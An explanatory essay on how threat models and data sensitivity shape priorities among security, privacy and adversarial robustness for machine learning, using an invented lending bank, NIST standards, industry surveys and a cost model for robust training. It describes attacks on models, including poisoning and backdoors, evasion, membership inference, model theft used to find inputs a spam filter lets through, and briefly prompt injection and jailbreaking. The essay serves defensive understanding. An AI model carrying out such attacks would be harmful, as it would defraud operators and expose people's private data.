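# How threat models and data sensitivity set priorities among security, privacy and adversarial robustness in machine learning

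## The three aims and how they are ranked

In machine learning, a computer works out rules from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Training produces a model, which is a set of numbers (sometimes billions) that turns an input such as a photograph or a loan application into an output such as a name or a credit decision. Banks, hospitals, carmakers and phone companies run these models on ordinary computers, so the models have all the usual security problems. They also add new ones, because a model can carry traces of the examples it learned from, and a patient attacker can often find inputs that it gets wrong.

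Organisations that run machine learning systems pursue three aims. General security means protecting computers, accounts, networks, software and suppliers, whether or not machine learning is involved. Privacy means limiting what anyone, including the operator, can learn about the people whose data a system holds or was trained on. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to behave correctly when someone manipulates its inputs or training data.

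No operator can maximize security, privacy and adversarial robustness all at once, because resources are limited and some protections lower a model's accuracy or weaken other protections. Every operator therefore ranks these aims, even if not deliberately. The ranking depends mostly on the threat model and the sensitivity of the data. A threat model is a stated set of assumptions about who may attack, what they want, what they know and what they can do. Data sensitivity is how much harm would follow if the data leaked, changed or disappeared.

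### One bank, three failures

Consider an invented bank, subject to real kinds of attack, that lends to people who want to combine several debts into one. An applicant enters their income, debts, occupation and address in a web form, and a model returns a score between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that the applicant will keep up the payments. The bank lends if the score is above 0.7. It trained the model on the files of 40,000 past customers.

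General security fails when a caller talks a bank administrator into giving up a password and copies the customer database. The thief never uses the bank's model, so the theft would succeed even if the bank had trained that model under differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change a result, and hardened it against misleading applications.

Privacy can fail even when no password is stolen. A man in a custody dispute knows his former wife's finances in detail from the divorce. He enters them into a bank's public application form, and the model returns a score of 0.99, compared with about 0.8 for invented people much like her. Models tend to give more confident answers on records they were trained on than on new ones, so he concludes that she was once a customer of the bank, which serves people with debt trouble. The bank's access controls had nothing to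 block, since he used the form as any applicant would. Hardening the model against manipulated applications would not have stopped him either, because the details he entered about her were true.

Robustness failures are harder to notice. An applicant whom the model scores at 0.64 changes "self-employed" to "consultant", moves a credit-card balance into his partner's name and applies again, and his score rises to 0.73. He hasn't broken into a computer or learned anything about another customer. Differential privacy limits how much one past customer's file can change the model, but not how much one line of a new application can change the score.

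The aims overlap. Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025) point out in *Threat Modeling for AI* that attacks on a model often start with ordinary software flaws. A thief who breaks into the bank's servers can copy the model along with the customer files, then use the copy to search at leisure for applications the model will wrongly approve. This is some reason to put general security first in any ranking, though neither the former husband nor the self-employed applicant needed to break in.

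### Privacy is more than confidentiality

Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read something. Privacy is broader, partly because authorised people can misuse what they read. Cavallaro and De Cristofaro (2023), in *Security and Privacy of AI*, recall that the AI company DeepMind used medical records from Britain's National Health Service for purposes beyond direct patient care, the basis on which they were collected.

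The other reason is that outsiders who can query a trained model may be able to extract information about its training data from the answers, however well the data was protected during training. Cryptographic methods let several parties train a model together without reading each other's data. But in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) warn that these methods protect the data only during training.

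Better engineering may not remove the leak entirely. Vassilev and colleagues cite Vitaly Feldman's proof that a model sometimes has to memorise training labels to come close to the best possible accuracy on new cases. For example, if the bank has had only one customer who farmed oysters, the model learned about oyster farmers only from her data, so its answer about the next one also gives information about her.

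### What goes into a threat model

*SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), an early attempt to map the whole field, starts from the principle that a system's security is meaningful only relative to the attackers its builders meant to keep out. A useful description of an attacker covers their goal, knowledge, access and resources.

An attacker may want to extract secrets, force a particular wrong output, or make the system useless for everyone. These goals threaten, respectively, confidentiality, integrity and availability, the three traditional aims of computer security. Attackers also differ in how much they know. A white-box attacker has the model's full details, a black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs, and a gray-box attacker falls in between. Few real attackers have white-box knowledge, but researchers assume it because a defence that holds against the best-informed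 attacker should hold against the rest.

Access is what the attacker can reach or change. Some attackers can only submit queries or alter the inputs they send. Others can slip records into the training data, change the model itself, or edit the source code, including open-source libraries on which the code depends. Resources are money, time, computing power and the number of tries, which is often decisive. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to find an input that fools a classifier. An attacker can easily send that many to a service that labels photographs for anyone. At the bank, each query is a loan application under somebody's name, and a limit of three per person per month would stop the self-employed applicant long before he reached 1,000. A criminal ring with a stock of stolen identities could carry on, so the same limit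 may be enough for one bank but useless for another.

Researchers have repeatedly assumed too weak an attacker in their threat models. They published defences against manipulated inputs after testing them only on weak attacks, and others then broke them. Vassilev and colleagues mention one group that circumvented 13 such defences by tailoring the attack to each. An operator who assumes too strong an attacker, however, gives up accuracy to prevent attacks that may never happen.

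### The main attacks

**Evasion** means changing an input so that a trained model gives the wrong answer. The attacker looks for the smallest change δ to an input x that makes the classifier C give a different answer, C(x + δ) ≠ C(x). In a photograph, the change should be too small for a person to notice. On a loan form, the size of the change hardly matters, but the new entries have to be consistent with the applicant's payslips in case someone checks. Cavallaro and De Cristofaro stress this difference because an attack that works on a model's internal numbers may not correspond to any input that someone could submit.

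People who try to evade machine learning systems in practice often use no mathematics. In the second half of 2020, ID.me, a company that checked faces for several US state workforce agencies, detected more than 80,000 attempts to fool its verification and claim pandemic unemployment benefits. The attempts used masks, deepfakes and pictures or videos of other people. US prosecutors later said that a New Jersey man had worn wigs to get fake driver's licences past the service as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

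In a **poisoning** attack, someone tampers with training data or training updates to corrupt the resulting model. The attack may make the model worse overall, change its answers for a few chosen cases, or create a backdoor, which makes the model give a wrong answer when a hidden signal is present. Suppose the bank retrains every month on recent loans. A fraud ring could take out small loans, name the same fictitious employer on each form and repay on time, so the model learns to treat that employer as a sign of reliability. The ring then applies for large loans and disappears without repaying. Poisoning is hard because it requires influence over training, but attackers can get that influence over systems that learn continuously from the public. Vassilev and colleagues describe attackers who sent millions of emails to corrupt Gmail's spam filter so that later malicious messages would get through.

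**Membership inference**, the former husband's attack, means working out whether a given person's record was in the training data. The simplest version uses the loss, which measures how wrong the model was on a record. A common choice is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the true outcome. Suppose the average loss on training records is 0.10. A record with p = 0.98 has a loss of about 0.02, so the attacker guesses that it was in the training set, because its loss is below the average. With p = 0.70 the loss is about 0.36, and the attacker guesses that it was not. More careful attackers train imitation models, some with the record and some without, and check which group the target model resembles. Withholding the score does not fully solve the problem, since researchers have built versions that need only the final yes or no.

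**Model inversion** means reconstructing features of the training data from a model. An attacker who knows a customer's occupation, address and score could try each income band and keep the one for which the model returns that score. How far this counts as a privacy breach is disputed. Cavallaro and De Cristofaro argue that much of it merely shows machine learning working as it should, because anyone who learns that certain jobs go with certain incomes can guess a stranger's income, even if the stranger never dealt with the bank. They seem right to count as harm to people in the data only what the model reveals about them beyond what it reveals about everyone else.

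**Model theft**, or extraction, means copying a model by querying it. Simple models can be copied with very few queries. If the bank uses logistic regression, the logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), is a weighted sum of the form's entries plus a constant. With 20 numerical entries there are 21 unknowns, so 21 well-chosen applications with precise scores are enough to solve for all of them. Attackers cannot get an exact copy of a large neural network, so they aim for a model that performs about as well. Vassilev and colleagues classify model theft as a privacy attack, as the field tends to, but it fits better under general security because the immediate loss falls on the bank. Attackers often steal a model to prepare for another attack, because a copy gives a black-box attacker something close to white-box access.

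### Rating how sensitive the data are

A list of possible attacks does not show how much harm each would do. To assess this, US federal agencies use a method from Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 199, NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004). Private operators of critical infrastructure may also use it.

An agency lists each type of information on a system and separately rates the harm that would result from a loss of confidentiality (someone reads it without permission), integrity (someone improperly changes or destroys it) or availability (people cannot get it when they need it). Each rating is low for a limited adverse effect, moderate for a serious one, and high for a severe or catastrophic one, such as loss of life. For each of the three aims, the system then gets the highest rating given to any of its information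 types.

In one NIST example, a power plant's control system distributes electricity to a large military installation and holds both live sensor readings and routine office information.

| | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor readings | not applicable | high | high |
| Office information | low | low | low |
| System, highest of each column | low | high | high |
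| System, after managers' review | moderate | high | high |

The managers raised confidentiality in the last row because a leak about how the system works could do more damage than a leak of the office files. Under a companion standard, NIST's *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems* (2006), or FIPS 200, the highest of the three ratings then sets the level of the whole system. The plant's system is therefore high-impact and starts from the strictest of three sets of security controls. NIST takes the maximum because the objectives depend on one another, so a breach of one usually harms the others.

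The method works well for ranking systems against each other, but much less well for ranking the three aims within a system that runs a model, partly because its last step hides why a system was rated high. A plant where false readings could kill people and a police database whose exposure would be disastrous end up on the same level, although their operators should worry about quite different attackers. FIPS 199 ratings also measure harm but not likelihood. NIST tells agencies to combine them with information about threats and vulnerabilities, which is needed to estimate risk exposure (the probability of an attack multiplied by the harm it would do).

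NIST's ratings can also understate the risk from a model. To keep matters simple, NIST left running programs out of the rating and assumed that the most sensitive information on a system would give a fair worst case. If the bank copies its loan model to a marketing server that otherwise holds only brochures, the server rates low unless someone lists the model as information in its own right. An attacker could still use the model to learn who was in debt. A single confidentiality rating is too coarse for models as well. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues split confidentiality into four abilities, ranging from reading an entire asset to observing that someone uses it. Membership inference falls under one of the four, inferring an asset's properties from its visible effects.

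Evasion fits the three aims worst. The self-employed applicant altered none of the bank's records. He put false entries on his own form, the model ran as trained, and the bank made a bad loan. One could loosely call the false entries a loss of integrity, but an official reviewing a list of stored information for possible tampering would probably not think of him.

### Two defences and their prices

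Differential privacy is the most exact answer to membership inference. Let M be a training procedure, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's record. M is differentially private with privacy budget ε (epsilon) if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Training would have been almost as likely to produce the same model without any one person's file. A smaller ε means stronger protection. The probabilities with and without the file can differ by a factor of at most 1.11 at ε = 0.1 and at most 2.72 at ε = 1. If the former husband begins by thinking it equally likely that his wife was or was not a customer, the probability he assigns to her having been one can never exceed e^ε / (1 + e^ε), which is 52% at ε = 0.1, 73% at ε = 1 and more than 99% at ε = 5. A common looser version adds a small term δ to the right-hand side to allow for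 rare cases where the bound fails.

Differential privacy reduces accuracy, because training has to add noise to mask each individual, and the noise distorts results for small groups the most. Organisations therefore often choose privacy budgets (ε) far larger than theory recommends. For its 2020 release, the US Census Bureau used ε = 19.61, which in theory lets one person's data change the probability of a result by a factor of about 330 million. Vassilev and colleagues explain that the worst-case analysis is often too pessimistic, and they recommend also measuring the actual leakage, for instance by planting made-up records in the training data and testing whether an attacker can detect them. Differential privacy does little for the other aims. It does not prevent model theft, and a presentation of NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* lists a hacked server among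 the hazards, because the method does not necessarily protect stored data. It can weaken some poisoning attacks, because it limits the influence of any single record.

Adversarial training, the best-known defence against evasion, means training a model on deliberately perturbed examples. Its objective has two layers:

min over θ of E[ max over δ ∈ Δ of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

Here f is the model, θ its adjustable numbers, x an input, y the correct answer, L the loss, and E the average over the training data. For each example, the inner part searches the set Δ of permitted changes for the one that makes the model most wrong, as an attacker would. The outer part represents the defender's task of adjusting θ so that the model does as well as possible on those worst cases. This method lowers accuracy on unmodified inputs, and it makes training much longer because the search must be repeated many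 times.

The protection that adversarial training gives depends on Δ, which is the threat model in mathematical form. If the bank trains against misstatements of income of up to 5%, it gains little protection against an applicant who changes his occupation. The protection is also empirical. Cavallaro and De Cristofaro note that adversarial training lacks the formal guarantee that certified methods can offer. The bank therefore has to choose ε and Δ before training begins, and the formulas do not determine either value.

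### The choice that NIST leaves open

Vassilev and colleagues report in their taxonomy that systems optimised for accuracy alone tend to do badly on adversarial robustness and fairness, while systems optimised for robustness may lose accuracy and treat groups less fairly. They write that in most cases "there is no mathematically best trade-off."

They illustrate the point with a diagram of a hypothetical case, with accuracy on one axis and adversarial robustness on the other. A region marks the achievable combinations. Its outer edge is the Pareto front, where improving one quality means giving up some of the other. Any point inside the edge is inefficient, since another model does better on at least one quality and no worse on the other.

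Suppose the bank has trained three versions of its model. Version A judges 92% of honest applications correctly and 30% of manipulated ones, version B 88% and 65%, and version C 86% and 60%. The bank can discard C because B is better on both measures. The diagram doesn't show whether A or B is better, since that depends on how many applicants cheat and what a bad loan costs. This is also why Vassilev and colleagues want researchers to measure the qualities together and plot the results. A defence tested only for robustness may look like progress when it has merely gained robustness at the expense of another quality.

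The diagram has two axes, but a real operator needs more. It has no axis for privacy, which appears in the taxonomy's list of conflicts mainly as conflicting with fairness. The list does not pair privacy with adversarial robustness, although researchers have measured conflicts between the two defences on face images and other data. The diagram also has no axis for general security, perhaps because measures such as stronger passwords do not reduce a model's accuracy. These measures still compete with the other defences for the same budget.

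On picking a point on the edge, Vassilev and colleagues state only that organisations may have to accept trade-offs and set priorities according to the system and its use. Their taxonomy "deliberately leaves aside" how organisations should make such decisions, given the variety of attacks and the limits of the defences. They also recommend no level of acceptable risk, because it varies too much from one use to the next. These omissions are defensible in a taxonomy, but the bank still has to choose between A and B.

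## What organisations say they put first

Few organisations set priorities as deliberately as the invented bank must. Most of those that researchers have questioned built on their existing security. They put their staff and tools into general security, worry most about leaking data, and give few resources and little thought to manipulated inputs. The evidence comes from a few interview studies and many surveys, and companies that sell security products paid for a good number of the surveys.

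### The 2020 interviews

For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed 28 organisations that already relied on machine learning. At each, they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure. All 28 said that AI security mattered to their business. Only six, all large companies or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on models and defences against them. One security analyst named targeted phishing emails and malware as the main threats and said that attacks on models looked "futuristic". Of the 25 organisations that properly answered whether they secured their machine learning systems, 22 did not yet do so.

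The interviewers also asked each organisation to pick the one attack that would hurt it most. Ten picked poisoning, six model theft, four model inversion, four a backdoored model, three membership inference and two evasion. These add up to 29, although there were only 28 organisations with one vote each. Siva Kumar and colleagues suspect that poisoning came first because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and was posting abuse within a day. A financial technology firm mentioned Tay when it explained its fears for a system that recommends financial products. A famous incident may therefore have influenced this ranking more than any estimate of risk did.

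Evasion may have come last because none of the organisations made physical products such as cars or drones. That doesn't fully explain it, since a lender can lose money to evasion through a web form. But if most firms don't need robust models, as some researchers argue, the low ranking was sensible.

The sample leaned towards organisations that already cared about security. Ten of the 28 were cybersecurity firms, none was a startup, and most were in the United States or Europe. Even so, many of the security analysts assumed that popular free software for building models already resisted attacks, and some organisations that rented models expected the provider to handle attacks. Organisations that believe their supplier has taken care of robustness have no reason to include it when they rank their priorities.

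Later academic work on practitioners is also small in scale. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier studies. Bieringer and colleagues found that staff at small companies often confused attacks on models with ordinary security problems, and Boenisch and colleagues found that practitioners put working software ahead of security and privacy. Kakkad and colleagues' own evidence on industry is weak, because it comes from a ten-minute online questionnaire given to 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity. Those with a background in security worried more about attacks on models, while a background in machine learning made no statistically significant difference. This is at most a hint that the ranking depends on who answers.

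### What they worry about now

The largest recent survey is PwC's *2027 Global Digital Trust Insights* (2026), which questioned 3,934 business and technology leaders in 71 countries between May and July 2026. More than a third of them worked at companies with revenues of at least $5 billion. Half of the security leaders put attacks on AI systems among the five threats they were least prepared for (Markovic, 2026, *Botnets, adversarial attacks and data poisoning top leaders' AI threat list*). Attacks on cloud services came next with 40%, then breaches at suppliers and other third parties with 34% and ransomware with 33%.

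The threats a company feels least prepared for are not necessarily the ones it puts first. A company that has spent most of its security budget on ransomware for years may leave ransomware off the list because it feels ready. Attacks on AI systems may therefore rank high partly because companies have given them low priority so far. The figures also cannot be compared directly with the year before. In PwC's *2026 Global Digital Trust Insights*, leaders picked only their top three threats, and 33% named cloud attacks. The rise to 40% may come entirely from the longer list.

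The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) surveyed 804 executives, academics, and civil-society and public-sector security leaders between 25 August and 1 October 2025, and asked what concerned them most about generative AI. Data leaks came first with 34%, up from 22% a year earlier, while the "advancement of adversarial capabilities" fell from 47% to 29%. That phrase refers to criminals and spies using AI to improve their own attacks, not to adversarial robustness.

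Data leaks also tied for first among the concerns of 209 security professionals surveyed by the publisher O'Reilly in September 2026. *Security pros reckon the biggest AI risk comes with an employee badge* (Markovic, 2026) reports that 49% counted data leaking through commercial AI tools among their main concerns, and the same share worried about staff trusting unchecked AI output. Only 11% worried about prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that a language model reads so that it will follow them.

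These professionals usually think of a leak as an employee pasting a customer list into a chatbot. This is a privacy problem if the list describes people, but it is quite different from membership inference. Differential privacy would not prevent it, because the employee hands over the records themselves. Rules on which tools staff may use seem to help. At companies with a comprehensive AI policy, 17% of O'Reilly's respondents described the use of unapproved tools as widespread, compared with 35% at companies with only a basic policy. Companies with comprehensive policies may also be more careful in other ways.

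The security specialists Lenny Zeltser and Sounil Yu surveyed more than 300 security professionals about particular parts of AI systems for their *AI Security Decisions Report*. The survey opened in July 2026. Respondents worried most about runtime data, meaning the prompts, retrieved documents and stored memory that a system works from, and about agent identities, meaning the credentials that AI agents use to get into other systems. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Zeltser and Yu recruited openly and invited readers to pass the survey on, so the respondents chose themselves and probably care more about AI security than most of their colleagues.

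### Whether worry tracks risk

None of these questions covers how likely an attack is or what it would cost, so the answers do not measure risk exposure. In O'Reilly's survey, 55% of respondents had met AI-written phishing emails in the past year, but only a quarter listed them as a top concern. Mike Loukides of O'Reilly suspects that people are used to phishing, since staff get regular training and filters catch many of the messages. If so, respondents are rating the danger that remains after existing defences. Their answers are a reasonable guide to where to spend more money, but they don't reliably show which defences matter most.

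Loukides thinks 11% is too low for prompt injection. He cites research that found hidden text meant to fool AI in roughly one résumé in a hundred. At that rate, an employer with 5,000 applications a year would receive about 50 such résumés, and its staff might never notice any of them.

People also worry more about risks they can see. ITPro's *IT teams are bullish on AI tools* describes a survey by the security company Heimdal in which 56% of British respondents named data leakage as a concern, compared with only 27% among British teams with no view of how their colleagues used AI. Those teams were probably not safer than the others. Answers also differed by rank, with 29% of executives in the United States but only 7% of practitioners saying that AI risk was under control.

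The surveys' sponsors are another reason to doubt the results. The security company Darktrace surveyed more than 1,500 professionals and reported that data exposure was the top risk, named by 61%. It launched a product for securing AI the same day, according to BetaNews' *Over 75 percent of cybersecurity professionals worry about AI agent risks*. Check Point, another security company, reported that 54% of 1,042 professionals had had an "AI-related security incident", but that category was broad. According to IT Brew's *54% of cybersecurity and IT pros faced 'AI-related security incident'*, the most common kind, at 41%, was staff using AI tools without permission, which may not have caused any harm.

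Expert panels have the same problem. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank what the field should do to secure AI. A national strategy to deter foreign states from stealing or sabotaging AI came first for importance, followed by sharing information about incidents. Specifications for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, came second for cost-effectiveness. Three of the paper's 12 authors work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming, and they helped to design the interviews and the workshop. The paper discloses this in detail, and the research organisation RAND had reviewers check for bias. The ranking may still be right, but a reader cannot tell how much it would have changed if someone else had written the questions.

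Leaks also came first or joint first in surveys by the World Economic Forum and O'Reilly, which don't sell security software, so sponsorship alone doesn't explain the worry about leaks. The telecoms company Verizon studied more than 31,000 security incidents between November 2024 and November 2025 for its yearly report on data breaches. IT Brew reports that Verizon found 67% of people using AI services on company devices did so through accounts their employer did not control. Employers cannot easily see or delete what goes into those accounts. The figure doesn't measure the resulting harm, but it suggests that opportunities for leaks are common.

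### Where the effort goes

Zeltser and Yu also asked how organisations protect their AI systems. The most common answer was the general security tools and processes they already have, followed by features built into AI and cloud services, controls made in-house, and products made specifically for AI security. The parts that make agents work, including the two that worried respondents most, were the least likely to have their own protection. Starting with general tools is understandable, since an agent's password can leak in the same way as an employee's. But passwords and firewalls do little to stop an authorised user from submitting an input meant to mislead the model.

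Far more organisations assess AI tools than test them with attacks. In the World Economic Forum's 2026 survey, 64% of organisations had a process to assess the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37% a year earlier, and 40% repeated the review periodically. But IANS, a research firm that advises security chiefs, reports in *CISO data reveals temporary AI risk confidence* that 71% of chief information security officers have not tested their AI systems at all, although 66% have a policy on AI. Both findings may be right, because an assessment can consist of reading a supplier's paperwork. IT Brief New Zealand reports from the same research programme that 74% of AI environments draw data from outside sources, any of which could carry a prompt injection, which makes the lack of testing more worrying.

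Data protection shows the widest gap between what organisations say and what they do. In a PwC survey, 51% of respondents said data protection and trust was shaping their spending priorities, compared with 46% for defence against AI-enabled attacks and 45% for the security of AI systems and agents. (PwC calls these top choices, but respondents must have been able to pick several, since the figures total more than 100%.) Yet only 49% of organisations had fully implemented data classification (rules for labelling data by sensitivity). On average, organisations had implemented three of seven basic data protection measures, and only 5% had implemented all seven, down from 7% the year before.

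The missing labels matter more than the other gaps because a ranking by sensitivity, such as NIST's, starts from them. Suppose the bank has never labelled its files, and its analysts train one model on the number of visitors to each branch and another on customers' applications for help with debt, some of which mention illness or divorce. The debt model may need a small privacy budget (ε), but the branch model doesn't need differential privacy at all. Without labels, the security team has to either guess which model needs protection or treat the two alike. Treating them alike either makes the branch model less accurate for no benefit or leaves the applicants' data exposed.

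PwC's 49% counts only full implementation, so some of the other companies have probably labelled part of their data, and a team can classify the training data for a single model without waiting for the whole company. Still, many organisations could not judge how harmful a leak was even after it happened. LBC's *Sensitive data exposed through workplace AI* describes a survey, paid for by the security company BlackFog, of 400 security decision-makers in Britain and the United States in September 2026. Of these, 62% could identify which users or departments were sending data to AI tools, but only 48% could produce records of what types of information had left.

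### What vendors will pay to hear about

Companies also reveal their priorities in the rules they publish for outsiders who find flaws in their products. Some pay outsiders to report flaws, in schemes known as bug bounties. A promise to pay is better evidence of priorities than a survey answer, because it commits the company to spending money. Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products, drawn from lists by the market analyst Gartner. Of these companies, 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws of any kind, and only 18% mentioned AI flaws. The study then counted how often policies accepted or excluded each type of flaw.

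| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Acting without permission | 8 | 0 |
| Model theft | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Inference attacks | 4 | 1 |
| Evasion | 4 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Jailbreaking (talking a model out of its safety rules) | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (made-up answers) | 1 | 6 |

The vendors never excluded the first two, which are classic failures of general security. Model theft, in which the vendor loses its own property, ranks close behind. Of the 264 companies sampled, four accepted evasion and one excluded it, so most have published no position on it. Rewards follow a similar pattern. Of 33 bounty schemes with public rewards for AI flaws, 20 used the same scale as for other flaws, nine paid more than for most comparable flaws and four paid less. None paid more for an AI flaw than for the worst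 conventional ones.

A vendor that excludes a problem may still care about it. Google explains in its policy that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be infeasible to prevent completely. OpenAI argues that problems of this kind do not suit bug bounties because it cannot fix them one by one, but it accepts reports through another channel. Policies that do not mention AI are just as hard to interpret. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has such a policy but has fixed a prompt-injection flaw. The counts are therefore better evidence of what vendors think they can repair than of what they think is dangerous. Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with publicly reported AI incidents and found that 41% of the incidents involved discrimination, toxic content or misinformation, while only 5% of vendors accepted reports about such problems. However, incident databases depend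 on news coverage, so they probably contain too few quiet technical attacks.

### Who decides

PwC asked chief executives, security leaders and risk leaders who was accountable for AI governance and risk. The most common answer was the technology function (29%), followed by a dedicated AI leader or team (26%) and the security chief or security function (17%). In Zeltser and Yu's survey, the most common answer was the security chief or central security leadership, though at fewer than half of the organisations. The results probably differ because PwC asked about AI risk in general, while Zeltser and Yu asked security professionals about security decisions.

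The ranking can change depending on who owns the decision. The World Economic Forum found that security chiefs worried most about ransomware, which stops an organisation's systems working, while chief executives were more concerned about fraud. At the bank, a technology chief judged on the loan model's accuracy might choose version A, which handles honest applications best, while a head of fraud might choose version B.

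Many organisations have no clear owner for AI security. One in eight of Zeltser and Yu's respondents said that several leaders shared responsibility for decisions about it with nobody primarily in charge, and as many said that their organisation had not settled the matter. Backslash Security's *The 2026 SANS AI Survey* reports on a survey by the training institute SANS, sponsored by Backslash, in which 76% of security teams had a role in governing AI but only 36% had a formal programme for managing its risks. The small group of Zeltser and Yu's respondents without settled accountability were about twice as likely to report no dedicated control for any part of their AI systems as those whose security chief was accountable. Zeltser takes this as a sign that many of these organisations have not yet made a deliberate decision about AI security. Another possible explanation is that the organisations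 with the most at stake both appoint an owner and buy controls.

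## Fraud and malware detection

Few organisations in those surveys worried much about evasion, and for many of them that may be sensible. Banks that screen for fraud and antivirus companies have more reason to worry, because attackers earn money whenever they fool the models. Fraudsters try to make applications look honest, ransomware gangs try to make their programs look harmless, and both can try again if they fail. Even so, making the models robust may cost more than it saves.

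### When robustness pays for itself

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies should not build robust models yet. Edward Raff now works at the security company CrowdStrike, so he is hardly a stranger to hostile users. The argument compares the risk exposure of an ordinary model with that of a robust one, using five quantities:

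- A, the accuracy of the ordinary model
- p, the share of all decisions in which someone is attacking the model
- z, the accuracy that the model loses when its builders make it robust
- c_n, the cost of an ordinary error
- c_a, the cost of an error on an attack

Raff and colleagues assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds. They write that every attack on the robust model fails, but in their equation the robust model gets attacks wrong as often as it gets honest inputs wrong. The expected costs per decision are then:

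ordinary model: c_n(1 − p)(1 − A) + c_a p

robust model: c_n(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + c_a p(1 − A + z)

The two models cost the same when c_a p(A − z) = c_n(1 − p)z. The left side is what robustness saves on attacks, and the right side is what it loses on honest inputs. Dividing gives the break-even ratio:

c_a / c_n = (1 − p)z / (p(A − z))

(The simplified version in the paper lacks one factor of z, and a later equation has a minus sign where there should be a plus. The results that the paper gives for equal costs are still correct.)

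If the two kinds of error are equally harmful, the condition reduces to z = pA. Suppose the ordinary model is 95% accurate and one decision in a hundred involves an attack. The robust model can then lose at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, which leaves it 94.05% accurate. If it loses five points, an error on an attack has to be 5.5 times as harmful as an ordinary error before the robust model is the better choice. If only one decision in a thousand involves an attack, it has to be about 55 times as harmful.

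A lender could face ratios of this size. Raff and colleagues point out that an honest borrower who should not have got a loan may still repay some of it, voluntarily or by court order, while a fraudster may have moved the money to a country that won't cooperate. Suppose the invented bank loses $10,000 to each fraudster, and its ordinary errors, many of them refusals of good customers, cost $500 on average. The ratio is then 20, so the robust model is worth having if one application in a hundred is an attack but not if one in a thousand is, and the bank probably doesn't know the actual rate.

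Training adds to the price. Raff and colleagues cite estimates that an ordinary model costs between $40 and $100,000 to train, and that a robust one can need 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing. The bank pays this premium once per training run, while the other costs arise with every decision. To compare them, it has to divide the premium D by N, the number of decisions the model makes before the next training run:

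c_a = (c_n(1 − p)z + D/N) / (p(A − z))

If an ordinary error costs $10 and the earlier values of 95%, 1% and five points hold, robustness breaks even when an error on an attack costs $55. A training premium of $100,000 raises that threshold to $66 when spread over a million decisions and to almost $1,170 over 10,000. A card company that checks millions of payments a day can therefore nearly ignore the cost of training, but a small lender can't.

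### Which attacks to expect

The value of p depends partly on what attackers know. Raff and colleagues rated each type of attack for an average company, using the usual division into black-box, gray-box and white-box attackers.

| Attack | Black-box | Gray-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | unrealistic | unrealistic | impractical |
| Model inversion and model theft | solvable | solvable | impractical |
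| Evasion | realistic | realistic | impractical |

Raff and colleagues call an attack realistic if it could well succeed and a robust model would be an important defence. A solvable attack could also succeed, but existing techniques remove most of the risk. Unrealistic attacks are unlikely unless the company is negligent, and impractical ones require so much information that they are not worth the attacker's effort. These ratings are the researchers' judgment, not measurements.

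Raff and colleagues consider white-box attacks impractical because anyone with full access to a model usually has an easier way to do harm. Someone who has broken into a bank and copied its model can probably also change the loan records. Malware writers can "pack" a program, scrambling its contents so that a scanner cannot read them, and this takes no knowledge of machine learning. Attackers with partial knowledge of a model also do much worse than those in the usual white-box tests. In one experiment that Raff and colleagues cite, partial-knowledge attacks succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for white-box attacks.

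The rating for model theft is harder to accept, because a fraudster may want a copy only to practise on. Raff and colleagues doubt that theft makes sense, since a thief could build their own model with similar effort and would always be behind the original. This is a good argument about thieves who want to sell a rival product. But in one of Raff and colleagues' own cases, someone used data that the security company Proofpoint attached to emails to build a copy of its spam filter, then used the copy to find messages that the real filter would let through. Raff and colleagues note that the damage was limited because other parts of Proofpoint's system remained in place.

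### Cheaper substitutes

Raff and colleagues would rather reduce p than pay for a robust model. Their measures mostly come from ordinary security and office procedure.

A company can reduce evasion by restricting who can get predictions and how often, for example by asking for a credit card before it opens an account. It can also add human-written rules on top of the model. At a bank, a clerk who compared the application form with a payslip would stop a self-employed applicant from passing as a consultant. Retraining also helps, because an attack takes time to develop and may not work on the next version of the model. But if the company uses a robust model, it pays the extra cost of robust training each time it retrains, so the two defences compete for money.

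Random audits, in which staff carefully work out the right answer for a sample of decisions, help the operator estimate p. If one decision in a thousand is an attack, an audit of 1,000 decisions finds one on average, but it finds none about 37% of the time. Finding none only shows that p is probably below 0.3%. At 0.3%, with the earlier values, robustness would still be worthwhile if an error on an attack cost more than about 18 times as much as an ordinary one. The invented bank, with a ratio of 20, therefore could not rule out the need for robustness. Audits also miss any attack that the auditors cannot recognise.

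Raff and colleagues suggest that a company guard against poisoning by digitally signing each training record together with its label. If anyone later alters the record or the label, the signature no longer matches. Attackers would then have to falsify records before the company signs them, for example by getting hired to label data. If the company discovered this, it could return to an older version of its data.

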